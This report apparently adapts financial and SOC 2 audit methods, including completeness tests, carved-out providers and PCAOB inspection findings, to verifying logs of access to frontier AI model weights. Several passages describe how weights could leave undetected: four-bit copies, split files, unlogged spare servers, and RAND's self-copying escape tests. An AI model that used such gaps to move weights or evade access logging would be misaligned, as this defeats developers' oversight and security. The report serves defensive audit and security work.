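Service auditors measure controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria. Among the security criteria, CC6 covers access, CC7 covers monitoring and incident response, and CC8 covers changes to systems. Each criterion is a general aim, and the company chooses controls it thinks will meet it. Two developers could therefore both satisfy CC7 with very different logs.

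The table shows some of METR's controls. The last column contains questions a reviewer would still have if a developer listed the same controls for a store of model weights. The questions are not a criticism of METR, which chose these controls for a platform that runs tests.

| Criterion | Aim | Some of METR's controls | What a reviewer of weight access would still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC6.2 and CC6.3 | Authorise users, and remove access that they no longer need | Quarterly access reviews, and checklists for departing staff | Do the reviews include service accounts and AI agents? |
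| CC6.7 | Restrict the movement and removal of information | Encryption of portable devices and of data sent over public networks | Would anything stop or record an authorised engineer copying the weights? |
| CC7.2 | Watch for signs of malicious acts and errors | Intrusion detection, a log management tool and automatic alerts | Does every weight store send its records to the tool? |
| CC8.1 | Authorise, test and approve changes | Approval before a change goes live | Does this include changes to logging settings and saved queries? |

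The criterion closest to completeness and accuracy is CC2.1, which is outside these groups. Under it, a company should obtain or generate "relevant, quality information" to support its controls. METR also lists the log management tool under this criterion, along with yearly self-assessments and vulnerability scans. None of the controls it lists specifically checks that every event reaches the tool. An auditor could reasonably find that such a set of controls meets the criteria without comparing the log with an outside source.

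A report can also help the reviewer judge whether a log is detailed enough. METR's description lists four fields for its main system log: the network addresses at each end of a connection, the username and the time. For a weight store, these fields would show who connected, when, and where the data might have gone, but not which file the person read or how much data was transferred.

### What auditors disclose about populations

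A-LIGN, Prog Leasing's auditor, needed a list of new hires before it could choose 25 of them. In the row for that test, A-LIGN does not state how many people the company hired, which system produced the list, or how it checked that nobody was missing.

In its other tests of the same group of controls, A-LIGN says it inspected documents "for a sample of new hires" or "for a sample of current employees". It gives a sample size only for the test that found exceptions, so the reader cannot tell how strong the evidence behind "No exceptions noted" is. If 5% of cases broke the rule, a random sample of five would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 25 would have a 72% chance.

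A-LIGN may still have done the work, because a service auditor may evaluate the company's information without describing every step to the reader. But without that description, a reader can't tell whether the auditor tested the list carefully or only looked at it quickly.

A reviewer who wants to rely on a test of log alerts should therefore ask the developer for permission to question its auditor. The reviewer should ask which query produced the list of alerts, whether the auditor read that query, and what independent record the auditor compared the list with. The auditor may have good answers, but if the developer refuses permission, the reviewer can use the report only as evidence that an auditor tested the control, not that the auditor's list was complete.

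A reader of a SOC 2 report can spot some weak tests. KPMG warns about the "test of one", in which an auditor looks at a single example of a control that should work all year. Inspecting one security alert shows that the alerting system has produced an alert, but not that staff dealt with alerts consistently. KPMG also advises readers to question reports in which the auditor mostly relied on asking staff.

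### Carved-out providers and controls left to customers

Many companies run their systems on someone else's computers. A company that does this can carve out the provider, which means that the auditor does not examine the provider's controls. The report instead lists the controls that the auditor assumes the provider has. All three published reports carve out providers: AWS in METR's, AWS and the data-centre company Flexential in Prog Leasing's, and Microsoft's Azure cloud and the software supplier TripStax in ATPI's.

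The controls that a company assumes its provider has in place can be narrow. METR stores data with AWS and uses its CloudWatch service for logging, but lists only two controls that it expects of AWS: physical security at the data centres and the destruction of old hardware. Prog Leasing had moved its cardholder data to AWS since its previous review. Its longer list for AWS includes door controls, cameras, fire protection and backups, but nothing about the completeness of AWS's records of who read a customer's files.

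A report may also list controls that the company's customers must operate. Prog Leasing lists seven, including that customers supervise how their staff use the service and immediately report compromised accounts. METR states that its commitments do not depend on any customer controls.

A gap in a log can fall between two clean reports. In this invented case, a developer keeps its weights with a cloud provider:

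- The provider's auditor tests whether the logging service delivers the records that customers have asked for, and finds that it does. The provider's report lists turning on read logging as the customer's job.
- The developer's auditor carves out the provider. It tests whether security staff review the alerts from the central log every day, and finds that they do.
- Nobody has turned on read logging for the weight store.

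Both opinions are correct, but the log contains no reads of the weights. The daily review may even look reassuring, because a store that sends no records triggers no alerts.

The reviewer can find the gap by comparing the two reports. The developer's report should contain a matching control, and a test of it, for every control that the provider leaves to its customers. The provider's report should also contain a matching control for every control that the developer assumes the provider operates. METR's management reviews AWS's SOC 2 report each year or delegates the review. An AI developer's reviewer should compare the two reports line by line, because reading only the opinion in the provider's report would not reveal the missing setting.

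The two reports also have to cover the same period. If the provider's report ends on 30 September and the developer's on 31 December, no auditor has tested the provider's controls for the last three months of the developer's period.

### Whether the weight store is inside the boundary

A developer can truthfully announce a clean SOC 2 report even if its auditor never examined where it stores its weights. Customers read these reports mainly to learn how a company protects their data, so a developer might reasonably choose its public chatbot as the system the report covers.

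The wording of the boundary determines what the auditor examined. METR includes whatever directly supports its service and excludes whatever supports it only indirectly. Under similar wording, a developer's report could include the servers that run the chatbot, along with the copies of the weights on them, but exclude the research storage that those copies came from. A model that the developer has not released would probably be outside the boundary, even though a thief might want it more than any other model.

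The reviewer should look for the weight store by name in the system description. If it isn't there, the developer can list the storage accounts, training clusters and backups that hold weights, and mark which ones the auditor's tests included. That list is entity-produced information, so the reviewer would have to test whether it is complete. It would still be more useful than a badge on a website, which may not identify the system.

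### Compliance software and uneven quality

Many companies prepare for a SOC 2 examination with software, such as Vanta (which METR lists), that connects to their systems and collects evidence automatically. This software can make evidence more reliable. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) notes that auditors can use it to pull data directly from a client's systems instead of collecting dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. For a log, this would remove the step at which an engineer could delete rows from an exported file.

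However, the software checks only the systems connected to it. KPMG gives the example of a tool that confirms encryption for every database it monitors, but someone still has to check whether it monitors all the relevant databases. If a developer has twelve weight stores and connects eleven, the dashboard can still show 100% logging coverage, because it doesn't count the twelfth. The twelfth store might be a server that a researcher set up for a week's work.

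The commercial arrangements around the software may be a bigger problem. Some vendors refer their customers to audit firms or sell a package that includes the audit. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) explains how this can threaten an auditor's independence. A vendor might set the audit fee, impose a deadline, or make the auditor pay for access to evidence. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor has a reason to accept such terms. The article advises auditors to turn down an arrangement or engagement if they cannot reduce these threats to an acceptable level. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) covers the same threats.

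Auditors under this kind of pressure can easily skip testing a population for completeness, because the test takes time and a reader of the finished report might never notice that it was missing.

In May 2026 the AICPA issued new guidance for its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA was concerned about firms whose examinations for different clients had identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. It regards such examinations as failing to meet professional standards in all material respects. A single file often won't reveal the problem, so a reviewer who sees warning signs may compare about five. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also has an article on the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor.

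Many of the critics have a commercial interest. In the Journal of Accountancy, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained of template reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman and the employers of the other auditors quoted there compete with the firms that issue cheap reports. One of those auditors, Sean Linton, said mid-sized firms face intense pressure on fees. KPMG also sells SOC 2 examinations. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

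Neither KPMG nor the Journal of Accountancy gives a count of poor reports, so the scale of the problem is unknown. The AICPA's guidance is better evidence than individual firms' complaints because the AICPA is warning about its own profession's work, though it also has a reason to protect the reputation of SOC reports.

#### The Delve allegations

The best-known case concerns Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company faked evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats these claims as unproven. Delve disputed them and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, said its customers' reports were similar because they used standard industry templates.

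Infinity Compliance (2026) reported that in early April Delve said its own investigation had found evidence of a malicious actor posing as a customer. Delve also parted ways with its backer Y Combinator, apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth, and offered customers free repeat audits from a new network of auditors.

Delve is partly right about templates. The opinions on Prog Leasing and ATPI match almost word for word apart from the names, dates and categories. METR's auditor, a different firm from Prog Leasing's, uses much of the same language. Identical opinions are therefore weak evidence of fraud. It would be much harder to explain identical risk assessments and test results, because companies with different systems face different risks.

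If the allegations are true, some customers may have passed on worthless reports in good faith. IANS warns that companies relying on flawed reports could also be liable. A reviewer should therefore look into the audit firm as well as the developer, starting with the firm's peer review results and the number of reports it issues per qualified employee.

A client can also deceive an honest auditor. In December 2025, US prosecutors indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor, accusing her of falsely claiming that required security controls were in place and of hiding deficiencies from auditors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026). The case concerns federal cloud security rules rather than SOC 2, and an indictment is not a finding of guilt.

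### An examination of the log itself

A developer could instead ask an accountant to examine the log directly. In 2020 the AICPA issued criteria for describing a set of data and evaluating its integrity. The company describes the data, including their purpose, the population they cover and the meaning of each field. The accountant then checks whether the data are complete and accurate according to that description.

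This has a clear advantage for the reviewer over a SOC 2 report, because the opinion would be about the log. The developer might describe its file as "every read of the four listed weight stores from 1 January to 31 March, in UTC", and the accountant would have to test whether the file was complete and accurate. A SOC 2 auditor could finish the examination without opening it.

The developer still writes the description, and its wording can make the accountant's task easier or harder. If the description is "all reads recorded by the main store's logging system", the file can be complete even if the system failed to record half the reads. If it is "all access to the weights, wherever they are", the accountant would need evidence that no untracked copies exist, and might be unable to give an opinion. The description covering the four listed stores is probably about as broad as an accountant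 could support, so the reviewer would need other evidence about whether the weights exist anywhere else.

The examination would also cover only one quarter's file, but a Type 2 report on the right controls could support every extract made during its period. A developer that expects regular reviews might need both.

The developer, the accountant and the reviewer would also have to agree in advance that a single missing read of a complete model is material. Otherwise the accountant might apply an ordinary threshold and give a clean opinion on a file that lacked a few dozen reads.

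## How often the testing falls short, and what it assumes about honesty

US inspectors often find that auditors relied on a company's data without properly testing it. In the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, about 17% of the comment forms that the PCAOB sent to audit firms described this fault. The figure also covers similar data, such as reports from service organisations.

A comment form comes fairly late in an inspection. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures*, inspectors who notice a possible fault first discuss it with the audit firm and may read more of its papers. If they still think there is a fault, they describe it on a comment form. The firm can reply, and the PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in its published report on the firm.

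The 17% is a share of comment forms, not of audits. If inspectors reviewed 100 audits and sent 60 forms, ten of them about untested data, those ten would be 17% of the forms but would concern at most 10% of the audits.

The PCAOB puts the most serious faults in Part I.A of its report, which covers audits where the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The opinion may still have been right, so the figure is also not a rate of wrong opinions. Similarly, a reviewer who never checks a log against an outside source may happen to receive a complete log.

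The inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its books or managers. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit industry, counted only one restatement tied to the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025. The number of companies with wrong accounts could be higher, because companies restate only errors that someone has found. The restatement followed an error in accounting for businesses that a company planned to sell, not an untested list, according to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C* (2026).

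### How inspectors choose audits

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and otherwise at least every three years. Its staff choose which audits to inspect, and the firm cannot influence the choice, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024). They usually review only parts of each audit, concentrating on complex areas, large risks and recurring faults.

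The PCAOB mostly inspects audits it considers risky. At each of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in 2025, inspectors chose 48 audits because of their risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies emerging problems chose another four. The PCAOB therefore warns that its selection does not represent all of a firm's audits.

The six firms' reports give a rough idea of how much choosing audits for risk raises the fault rate. Of the 234 audits chosen for risk in 2025, 36 (15%) had a Part I.A fault, compared with three of the 78 (4%) chosen in other ways. Across all firms, PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives expected Part I.A fault rates for 2024 of 37% in risk-based selections and 19% in random ones. The 2023 rates were 40% and 39%, so choosing risky audits barely raised the rate that year.

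### The latest figures

The PCAOB published its 2025 results for the six largest firms on August 13, 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that 8% of the Big Four audits inspected had Part I.A faults, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates at the other two firms were 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton.

The inspection reports also give the number of audits in which a firm did not sufficiently test data or reports it used to check the accounts. The table combines the BDO report with the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026).

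| Firm | Audits with this fault, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BDO | 9 of 29 | 6 of 30 | 5 of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 3 of 28 | 2 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| EY | 8 of 59 | 5 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| Deloitte | 3 of 56 | 2 of 63 | 1 of 64 |

KPMG and PwC are missing because each report lists only the firm's most frequent faults. Their numbers may be low but are not necessarily zero.

BDO and Grant Thornton improved much less at testing company data than they did overall. Between 2023 and 2025, their combined number of audits with any Part I.A fault fell from 40 to 19, while the number with untested data fell only from 12 to 10. More than half of their deficient audits in 2025 had untested data. The numbers are small, but failure to test company data may be one of the harder faults for a firm to fix.

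A related fault concerns data that the company uses in its own controls, such as the access report that a security manager reads every month. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) records three audits in which the firm did not sufficiently test the controls over such data, down from eight in 2023. At EY the number was nine in 2023, ten in 2024 and one in 2025.

Results are worse at many smaller firms. In 2024 the PCAOB estimated a Part I.A rate of 61% for the firms it inspects every three years that are outside the global networks. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). None of these figures covers SOC 2 examinations, so they are only indirect evidence about them.

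#### Whether the improvement is real

EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB attributed the smaller improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision.

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions the fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8%. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have fallen only to between 14% and 17%. The author puts the chance of a random fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but this estimate can't show whether audits improved or inspectors changed how they choose or judge them. The PCAOB itself cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

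The author suspects that the PCAOB's board or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculative. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft of its report and can later ask the SEC to review the findings. This process is confidential.

Readers of an inspection report therefore can't be sure that it is complete either. If someone removed a finding before publication, the published report would look the same as if inspectors had never made it. The article suggests a good test. The audit committee of a company that uses one of these firms can ask for the draft report, which the firm is free to share with it, and compare it with the final one.

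### Typical faults

The audit fault most relevant to access logs is choosing items to test from a list without sufficiently testing whether the list is complete. The PCAOB found this fault even in accounts where the auditor had identified a significant risk.

Inspectors found the same fault in tests meant to detect fraud. Managers can falsify accounts by making improper entries in the ledger, so auditors have to examine some ledger entries. In 2024 some audit teams chose these from a list that they had not sufficiently tested for completeness. The test would have missed any false entry that a manager had kept off the list. Even a complete list may not be enough, because managers can also change the figures while combining the accounts of several subsidiaries, without making an individual entry.

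Several other faults in the PCAOB staff's reports would be easy to repeat with a log:

- **Trusting a report because a system produced it.** Some teams did not test the controls over reports used in a company's control, relying instead on the fact that the information came from the system.
- **Forgetting data that aren't amounts of money.** Auditors failed to test the lists of pension scheme members and the oil and gas data that companies' specialists used in their estimates.
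- **Leaving a gap between two auditors.** One company used a service organisation to process its sales, and the company's auditor did not test the controls that the service organisation's report left to the company.

One weak test can also undermine another. When BDO audited a financial company, it planned a smaller sample of loans because it wanted to rely on a control over loan data. But it had not tested whether some of the data used in the control were accurate. The PCAOB considered the sample too small because BDO could not rely on the control. A reviewer who checks fewer log entries because the developer's security team reviews them every month could make the same mistake.

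In one audit, Grant Thornton knew that some people at the client had conflicting duties in handling payments to suppliers, and it tested four other controls that it thought would make up for this. Two of them didn't work, a third depended on someone who had conflicting duties, and the fourth did not cover every payment. The PCAOB concluded that the firm had not sufficiently evaluated whether these controls reduced the problem. When a developer says that other checks make up for an administrator's power to edit the log, an outside reviewer should ask whether those checks work, whether they depend on that administrator, and whether they cover the whole log.

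### Two audits that relied on unreliable systems

The inspection reports describe two audits in which the evidence was much like an access log. In both, computer systems recorded customers' activity, and each company calculated its revenue from those records. Both companies had already admitted that the IT general controls over these systems were ineffective, so the auditors had a clear warning.

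BDO audited the first company, a communications business. It used records of customer activity to test revenue, although it had identified a significant risk in that area. The PCAOB found that BDO had not done enough to test whether the records were accurate, given the failed controls. BDO could have compared some of the activity with evidence from outside those systems, such as payments or confirmations from customers. Any disagreement would have shown that the records were unreliable, but checking a few customers could not have shown that every record was right.

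Grant Thornton audited the second company for the first time that year. The firm tested deductions from revenue using reports from the affected systems, and its method depended on the controls that had failed. It tested the company's main type of revenue by examining transactions that the auditors had initiated themselves, but did not test the revenue from transactions initiated by regular customers.

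Reviewers could make the second mistake with planted test events too. If a reviewer has an engineer read the weights at 10:00 and then finds that read in the log, the reviewer has learned only that the system recorded that one read. Reads by other accounts, from other servers or through other software may take a different route and go unrecorded, so the reviewer should plant events on each route.

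These are inspection findings, not penalties, though the PCAOB can discipline a firm that does not deal properly with a fault. The PCAOB doesn't name the companies, and neither finding establishes that the revenue was wrong.

### What the standards assume about honesty

All these auditors did too little testing. But even an auditor who does every planned test can accept a forged record, and the standards allow this to some extent.

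Under paragraph .09 of AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents. US government auditing standards let auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. Under the attestation standards, the accountant assumes neither that the company's managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

An auditor can follow both approaches at once, staying neutral about a manager's honesty while accepting an ordinary invoice as real. This is sensible for most audits, because examining every document for forgery would be expensive and would usually find nothing. The weakness is that the auditor has no reason to doubt a good forgery.

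#### An invented fraud

The managers of a pump company that made 310 real sales in a year could inflate its revenue by inventing another 42. For each false sale, they would create a customer order, a shipping note, an invoice and a ledger entry.

The auditor receives a list of 352 sales and confirms that it matches the ledger. The auditor then picks 40 sales at random, compares each with its order, shipping note and invoice, and finds that everything agrees. The sample is large enough, since it has a better than 99% chance of including at least one false sale. The test fails because the people who invented the sales also made the documents the auditor uses to check them.

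An independent check would have produced a different result. The delivery company's records would show 310 deliveries, and the bank's would show no payments for the 42 invented sales. The auditor could also write directly to the customers. But the auditor should not accept these records from the managers without testing them, because managers who forge orders can also forge bank statements.

The delivery company's records also have to arrive before the auditor signs the opinion. If the auditor requests them in January but signs before they arrive in April, investors will already have relied on the false accounts.

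Now suppose the records arrive on time and the auditor asks about the 42 missing deliveries. A manager says those customers collected their pumps from the factory. That might be true, but the auditor has only the manager's word for it, and inquiry alone is not enough. If the auditor accepts the answer, the fraud goes undetected even though the right check turned up the missing deliveries. Asking the 42 customers, or looking for their payments in the bank's records, would show that the explanation is false.

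### Whether the method can catch deceit

One view is that auditors' methods are good at finding mistakes but poor at finding lies. Comparing two records often exposes a mistake, because a mistake in one usually leaves the other unchanged, but a liar can change both. Auditors also tolerate some errors, test only samples and accept most documents as genuine, and a dishonest manager who knows this can use it to avoid detection.

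The opposing view is that the rules are good enough but auditors don't always follow them. The rules rank outside evidence above the company's own and require auditors to resolve contradictions between sources. Following either rule properly would have exposed the pump company.

Inspectors find auditors breaking these rules. In 2024 the PCAOB staff described teams that did not ask customers to confirm what they owed and did not document why. Another team did not revise its original view of the risks after finding evidence that contradicted it. The staff also warned that auditors may anchor on managers' estimates and give too much weight to evidence that agrees with them.

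The 2025 reports contain similar cases. BDO used market information to check a company's assumptions without noticing that the two sometimes conflicted. Grant Thornton compared one of a client's assumptions with industry information but did not evaluate a significant difference between them. BDO also had not made all the required inquiries about fraud risks in four of its 29 inspected audits.

These cases support the second view, but they can't settle the argument. Inspectors look for departures from the standards, so their reports contain little about frauds that deceived auditors who followed every rule. A better test would be to collect known frauds and work out whether the required procedures, if carried out, would have exposed each one.

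The answer probably depends on how much of the evidence is outside the company's control. An invented sale is fairly easy to check because a real one involves a customer, a bank and often a delivery company. A manager who invents a sale has to deceive or recruit all of them, or keep the auditor from asking them.

A dishonest access log is harder to check because whoever keeps it can simply leave out a read that happened, so there may be no forged document to examine. If the developer also runs the storage, the network and the approval system, no customer or bank has its own record of the missing read. The rule about outside evidence is still right, but the reviewer can follow it only if someone outside the developer's control recorded the read at the time.

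## Carrying the tests over to model weights

Nobody appears to have published an audit, or a guide to one, that tests a log of access to model weights in all the ways auditors test other company records. The audit programme set out here is therefore an inference from audit practice. Published guidance covers parts of it, but no developer or reviewer has shown that the programme works.

### What existing guidance asks for

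RAND's five security levels describe the log a developer should keep. At the lowest level, the log records the account and time of each access. At the second, nobody can edit the log, and the developer must also either prevent unapproved copies of the weights or regularly search its network for them. At the third, the weights may exist in only a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people can make one. At the fourth, hardware protects the log, for instance with a one-way link that carries records to a separate network and lets nothing back.

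RAND's levels list security measures but not how to test them, so an auditor has to work out the tests. RAND did not intend the levels as a standard.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is the closest thing to an audit guide. Auditors who follow it check that logs record access to model weights, along with the type, time, actor and source of each event. They also check that the logs are hard to alter, that no one person has the combination of duties needed to tamper with them, and that the system raises an alert when logging fails.

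The strongest test in the guidelines is of the model inventory. Auditors obtain a list of every model the company developed or modified during the period, then compare it with training-job logs and deployment systems. This is a proper completeness test because it starts from records other than the inventory. For the access log, auditors sample access trails and look for missing entries, but the guidelines don't name a record that would reveal a missing read. The closest step is to match data centres' door records with access to models, which doesn't help when someone reads the weights remotely.

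An inventory of models is also much shorter than an inventory of copies, because one model can exist in dozens of places. Stealing any one of those copies is enough to obtain the weights.

Two broader proposals mention the same controls. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe an internal team that reports to the company's board and could examine weight protection, access controls and logging. In one of their hypothetical findings, the company deleted incident data under its normal retention rule before anyone could investigate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside audits to cover model theft. They define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so a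 reviewer who tests a weight-access log today should not claim to have ruled out deception.

### Stating the claim exactly

The reviewer first writes down what the developer is claiming. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that in October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A reviewer would have had to examine Microsoft's machines too, because the statement allows the weights to be there. The word "distribute" covers only what OpenAI chose to do, so the statement could have been true even if somebody had stolen a copy.

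The invented developer claims that only forty of its staff opened the files holding its most capable model over three months, and that no copy left its data centres. "Staff" might leave out contractors and AI agents. "Opened" might leave out a program that loaded the files because an engineer told it to. "Its data centres" might or might not include rented ones.

A company's "most capable model" is probably several models. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists versions that companies keep internally, such as those without safeguards and those that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief might prefer a version without safeguards to the public one. The essay notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report appears to group such versions under the main model's name. That may be enough for a public summary, but a reviewer needs each version listed separately.

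A reviewer who looks only for transfers of 400 gigabytes, the size of the invented model, would miss smaller copies that could still be useful to a thief. Weights take up less space if each number has fewer digits, and RAND notes that models stored with four bits per weight still perform decently. If the invented model uses 16 bits per weight, a four-bit copy takes up 100 gigabytes. RAND adds that, with some common designs, even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit copy would take up 25 gigabytes.

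The developer and the reviewer could agree on wording like this:

*From 1 January to 31 March, only the people, programs and agents on list A read, copied or moved the weights of model M, or of any version made from it. List B names every place where those weights existed. No more than 5% of them went anywhere else, whether in one file or many.*

The population is now every access to those weights, wherever they were. The 5% is a judgement that the two sides have to make and defend.

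### Testing the list of copies first

Suppose the developer's central store correctly logs all 41,940 reads in the quarter. In one of those reads, on 6 February, a researcher copies the weights to a spare server to track down a bug. The spare server keeps no log. Over the next six weeks, eleven people open the copy there, and one of them takes it home on a drive. The central log would still pass every test for completeness and accuracy, because it covers only reads from the central store.

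The reviewer should therefore test list B before spending weeks on any one log. Nevo and colleagues make a similar point about security in general, calling centralising copies of the weights a prerequisite for many other controls.

| Where weights exist | Where to look for a log of access | What could reveal a place missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, the copies a training job saves as it runs | The training cluster's storage system | The job's record of how often it saved |
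| The central store | The storage servers | Cloud bills for storage |
| Machines that run the model for users | The machines' login and command records | The list of machines that answer users' requests |
| Research copies and altered versions | The server that holds them, if it keeps a log | Searches of disks, and records of later training jobs |
| Backups | The backup software's record of restored files | The backup schedule and bills |
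| A partner's cloud | The partner's own log | Contracts, and written confirmation from the partner |

The machines that run the model are easy to overlook. Each one reads the weights from the store when it starts, which adds a row to the store's log. It then keeps the weights in memory and perhaps on a local disk, where an administrator of that machine could copy them without adding another row to that log.

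The reviewer can use training records to work out how many checkpoints a job should have produced. A job that saved the model every 1,000 steps for 90,000 steps should have produced 90. If the inventory lists 12, the reviewer asks for evidence that the developer deleted the other 78. The earliest checkpoints would be of little use to a thief, but the last few may be almost as good as the finished model.

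A reviewer can search the disks for copies that appear in no record. The Cloud Security Alliance wants companies to compare hashes of their checkpoints at least once a year to detect tampering, and a reviewer can use the same hashes to look for exact copies under other names. But a compressed copy has a different hash. A search for very large files would probably find it, unless someone had split it into small pieces. The reviewer can also compare the amount of data stored with the total size of the files on the developer's list. If a cloud account holds 31 terabytes and the listed files add up to 27, the remaining 4 terabytes could hold ten copies of the model.

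Accountants check that opening stock plus purchases, less sales, equals closing stock, and the same check works for copies of model weights. Suppose the developer had 14 copies on 1 January and recorded 23 new copies and 19 deletions during the quarter. It should have 18 copies on 31 March, but a search finds 19. Either somebody made a copy without recording it, or the developer recorded a deletion that never happened. The check would miss a copy made in January and deleted in February if nobody recorded either step.

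A running record of each model's history would make the inventory easier to build. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that records events in a model's history in a hash-chained file. An auditor can use the file to list everything recorded about one model between two dates. Copying the weights with an ordinary file command might not be recorded, so the reviewer would still have to search for unrecorded copies.

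A company with thousands of machines may never be able to prove that its list is complete. In that case the reviewer can still test the logs for the listed places, but has to limit the conclusion to those places.

### The audit programme

Once the list has passed, the reviewer identifies the log for each place and applies the tests of extracts and controls to it.

| Claim to test | Procedure | Evidence | What stays unproved |
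|---|---|---|---|
| The list of copies is complete | Start from training jobs, bills, backups and contracts, and look for each copy on the list; search the disks | Outside records, search results, partners' confirmations | That no copy exists on a machine nobody searched |
| Every listed place had a working log all quarter | Match places with logs; read the history of the settings; plant a read on each known route | Settings history, planted reads | That no unknown route to the weights exists |
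| The extract contains every logged event | Check the query, dates, totals and exported file | Query, daily counts, hash | That the system logged every event |
| Nobody altered the stored log | Test permissions, separation of duties and hash chains | Live settings, hashes held outside the company | That the records were true when the system wrote them |
| The log includes every access | Take events from other records and look for them in the log | Job schedules, key requests, network and cloud records | That no read escaped all of these records |
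| Only those on list A had access | Trace each account to a person, program or agent | Staff directory, approvals, job and task records | Who was using a stolen or shared account |
| No copy went elsewhere | Examine the size and destination of every transfer; compare with traffic at the edge of the network | Transfer records, network counts, limits on outgoing data | That nobody carried a copy out, or sent one in small pieces |

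The order of the rows matters because a failure in an early row limits every conclusion below it. For example, if a partner refuses to show its log, the reviewer can still learn a lot about the developer's own machines but cannot show that no copy went elsewhere.

Planted reads test ordinary routes well, but a thief may take another route. RAND's fourth level includes software that repeatedly tries to copy itself out of the protected environment, to test the isolation. A reviewer could also use those attempts to test whether the log is complete. If the people who run the log don't know when the attempts will happen, the reviewer can look for each one in the log afterwards. Any missing attempts show which suspicious events the log fails to record.

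RAND also suggests placing fake weights on a server that nobody has reason to use, so that opening them triggers an alert. Many experts doubt that such traps work. A thief who goes straight to the real files never touches the fake ones, so the traps cannot replace a complete log.

### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

Most of this method transfers easily. A reviewer can read a query or test who has permission to delete records in much the same way whether the records describe sales or reads of a file. Finding independent evidence that an event happened is harder, because financial accounts provide two kinds that an access log does not.

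The first kind of evidence is double entry. When the pump company sells a pump for $500 on credit, it adds $500 to its sales and $500 to the amount its customers owe. If a clerk enters only one half, the books don't balance. Leaving out both halves keeps the books balanced, but then the warehouse is one pump short and an unexpected payment arrives. The second kind of evidence is the customer's record of the purchase.

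A read of model weights has no matching entry and removes nothing that a stock count would show as missing. The file keeps the same size and hash, so the Cloud Security Alliance's hash checks would all pass after a theft. Although the copied weights have a recipient, a thief would not reply to an auditor's request for confirmation.

#### Records that can partly stand in

Job schedulers can replace some of the missing evidence for reads by programs, but not for a person who reads the files by hand.

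An auditor may be able to check the developer's access records against requests for encryption keys. At RAND's second security level, the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the keys in a separate management system. A usable copy requires the key, so the key system should have a record of every machine that opened the weights. But a machine may keep the key after its first request and use it for hundreds of reads, so the comparison is better for finding unlisted machines than for counting reads.

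Network equipment counts the data that leaves the storage servers. Suppose the reads in the log add up to 9,400 terabytes for the quarter and the equipment counted 9,412. The 12-terabyte difference is equal to 30 complete copies of the model. But it is only 0.13% of the total, which an accountant would normally ignore, and the addressing information that networks attach to every message could explain it.

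The comparison is more useful at the edge of the data centre, where there is less traffic and most of it may be text going to users. A physical limit there would be better still. RAND's fourth level uses hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to keep all the data leaving in a year below a small share of the weights' size, for example 5%. RAND advises developers to assume four-bit copies when setting such limits, so the invented model's limit would be 5 gigabytes a year. A reviewer who had checked every connection could conclude that no complete copy left over the network that quarter, even if the log was false.

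The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would prevent theft without hindering legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic has such limits but enforces them through its network rather than its hardware, so an administrator may be able to change them.

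A cloud provider's records are more independent, but they are weaker evidence if the provider has a large investment in the developer, and they don't exist if the developer runs its own data centres.

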